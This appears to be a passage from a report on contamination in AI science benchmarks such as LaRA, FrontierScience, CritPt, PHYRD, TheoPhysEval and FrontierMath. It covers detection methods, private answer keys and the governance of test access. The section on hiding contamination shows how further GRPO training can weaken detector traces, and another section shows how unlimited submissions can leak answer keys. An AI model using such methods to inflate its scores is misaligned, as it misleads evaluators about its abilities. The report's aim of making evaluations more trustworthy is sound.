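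*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect questions a model was trained on by measuring how its internal activations change when key information is removed from a question or the question is reworded. The best result was an AUC of 0.80. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of unseen questions, the method caught 46% of the training questions. At those rates, on a test of 1,000 questions, 50 of which had been in the training data, it would correctly flag 23 and wrongly flag about 48.

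Even that result may be optimistic, because the unseen problems all came from one 2026 competition, while the seen ones came from each model's training set. The detector may partly have learned to tell the two sources apart. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes earlier work in which a classifier could separate old questions from new ones without using the model.

A model's developer could also hide contamination, deliberately or not. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* describes models that were trained on solutions to test questions and then trained further with GRPO. The GRPO training weakened the traces that detectors rely on without erasing what the models had learned. No current method can reliably show that a model was trained on a particular question. Detecting training on a whole set of questions is easier, because weak evidence from each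 question adds up, but it requires a comparison set that matches in source, date and difficulty. A test's developers can provide one by withholding a random sample of their questions.

### Withheld questions, private keys and marker strings

OpenAI has published only 160 of FrontierScience's more than 700 questions, so it can look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on the public and private questions. It would need a large gap to be confident, because the two sets could differ in difficulty by chance. On the Research part, which has 60 public problems and about 140 private ones, such differences could give the gap a standard error of up to 8 points for a model that scores 40%. The comparison would also miss near-copies that raise both scores, as they did on MuSR.

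Withheld questions don't stay entirely secret once testing begins. Most leading models run on their developers' computers, so testers have to send the questions to the developer. A contract can forbid the developer to keep the questions or train on them, but outsiders can't easily verify that it complies.

CritPt publishes its questions but keeps the answers private, which prevents models from memorising them. However, anyone can solve the questions and post the solutions. A scoring service can also leak its answers if it accepts unlimited submissions, because a developer could change one answer at a time and see whether the total score changes. Limiting submissions largely prevents this.

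Some tests, such as GPQA, include a marker string in their files. This is a unique string of random characters that is easy to add and lets developers find and remove any training document that contains it. If a model can complete the string, it has probably trained on such a document, although the document may have quoted the marker without any of the test questions. The method depends on developers running the filter, and it fails when someone copies a question without the marker.

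### New and continually renewed tests

A test written after a model's training ended can't be in its training data, which is why AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench were useful for checking Qwen. This protection is temporary, because later models may train on the questions and agents with web access can find them once someone posts them. New questions can also closely resemble old ones.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, plan to keep adding problems to their test of theoretical physics. The test, released in October 2026, has 106 problems, most with four or five parts. In 63 "Reproduce" problems, a model derives a published result. In 43 "Discover" problems, the developers change a condition in a published study, such as a symmetry or a boundary condition, so that the published answer is no longer correct and the model has to work out which arguments still hold. The team plans to date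 each addition and keep earlier versions of the problems and scores, so that others can trace comparisons over time.

Comparing scores on the Reproduce and Discover problems gives a rough check on memorisation. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 68% of the Reproduce problems and 74% of the Discover problems, so memory of published results doesn't seem to explain its score. Qwen3.7-Max's score fell from 52% on Reproduce to 19% on Discover. That drop could mean Qwen relied more on results it had seen, but the two sets also differ in topic and probably in difficulty.

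Symbolic computation and literature search tools raised Qwen's score on the Discover problems to 40%. On the problems that all five models answered both with and without tools, calculation errors fell from 123 to 67 with tools, while conceptual errors rose from 70 to 75. The tools did not help the models recognise when a changed condition had invalidated an argument.

After an evaluation is updated, the average score may fall because the new problems are harder, so the developers need to run some of the same models on both versions. The software that Zhang and colleagues used to build PHYRD also produced 17,577 training prompts. If a paper supplied both a prompt and a test problem, a model trained on the prompts would have been trained on a near-copy of that problem. Developers who use one system to write both should divide the source papers between training and testing before writing any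 questions.

### TheoPhysEval

Chandra and colleagues used 50 unpublished problems. Each had to relate to current research, have a checkable answer that was hard to guess, and have a solution that nobody could look up. Contributors were also asked not to publish their solutions soon. The organisers accepted problems that AI could solve, so the set is meant to represent ordinary hard calculations, not just those that defeat models.

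Some problems came from research notes that the experts had never written up. More often, they changed a calculation from one of their recent papers. One problem is to find the Page time of a black string, an extended relative of a black hole. The Page time is when the entropy of the string's radiation stops growing. The original paper did the calculation in five dimensions, and the problem uses four. A solver has to find or reconstruct the published method, adapt the equations, and solve them numerically without being misled by singular points at the ends. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to solve it.

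Five agents attempted every problem once with web search and once without it. In both cases, they could write and run programs.

| Agent | Solved with search | Solved without search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

The agents gave 177 correct answers in total with search and 174 without it. Astra's three extra solutions could easily be due to chance, since each agent had one attempt in each setting. GLM did worse with search largely because a sign error early in a linked series of problems spread to later ones. Chandra and colleagues infer that the agents have memorised much of the physics literature, because several problems depend on formulas that the prompt doesn't give.

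A model can know the literature without having seen the answers, and physicists need that knowledge too. The published version sometimes misled the agents. With web access, Opus found the paper behind one problem and used its initial data instead of the different values in the prompt. Without web access, it used the prompt's values. Gemini and GLM applied the five-dimensional formulas to the four-dimensional black string. Changing a published calculation therefore seems to be a good defence against copying.

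Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. They then consulted the expert contributors, who found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected ones. These corrections make the final score more accurate, but each was made because Astra and an expert disagreed. If both had made the same mistake, nothing would have drawn attention to it.

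The secrecy was also incomplete. Some contributors had used AI tools to work out their solutions, so Chandra and colleagues say they can't rule out that the problems leaked to an AI company before the test. The solution to one problem appeared in print after the experiments, and they expect others to follow. They have published all 50 problems, which lets other physicists check them but will make high scores from future models harder to interpret.

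### Who may see a private test

Keeping an evaluation's answers private makes them harder for models to memorise, but it also makes errors harder for outsiders to find, so a private test with a 20% error rate can look like a very hard one. Outsiders found the wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam because its questions and answers were public, which also made it easy for models to train on them. CritPt's private answer key reduces that risk, but it meant that Ansari and colleagues could not compare their own answers with the official ones.

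Keeping a test secret also gives an advantage to anyone who is allowed to see it. The best-known case is FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI announced in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them, including the solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying. The two organisations had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. No evidence has emerged that it did, but rival developers and the public could not check.

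Epoch AI later explained who had access to what. It also set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, and withheld part of a harder set that it added in 2025. This was an improvement because Epoch AI could compare scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI had seen with scores on the rest. FrontierScience raises a similar concern, since OpenAI built the test, competes on it and holds all the private questions.

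An independent organisation could keep a test private without hiding the test's errors. It would commission the problems, publish the names of its funders, and list everyone who had seen the questions or answers. Before testing began, specialists with no stake in the results would solve each problem without seeing the answer key. They would sign confidentiality agreements that let them publish the number and type of errors they found. The organisation would publish a cryptographic hash of the questions and key so that anyone could later confirm that nobody had altered them.

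The organisation would then divide the problems at random into a public half and a private half. Researchers could inspect the public half immediately, and a gap between a model's scores on the two halves would be a sign of contamination. Developers would get a limited number of attempts at the private half, ideally on computers the organisation controls. For agents with web access, it would keep a record of every page they opened. After a year, it would replace the private problems with a new batch and release the old ones, along with the answer key and all the models' responses, so that outsiders could audit the old scores. It would test some models on both batches to check whether the new one was harder.

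The main requirement is expert time. If problems like TheoPhysEval's take about a day to solve, writing 50 of them would take at least 50 days of work, and checking them would take another 50. The test would need several hundred problems to detect a modest gap between scores on the two halves. Near-copies in the training data could still raise both scores, so some problems should change the conditions of a published result, as PHYRD's do, to catch a model that repeats the original answer.
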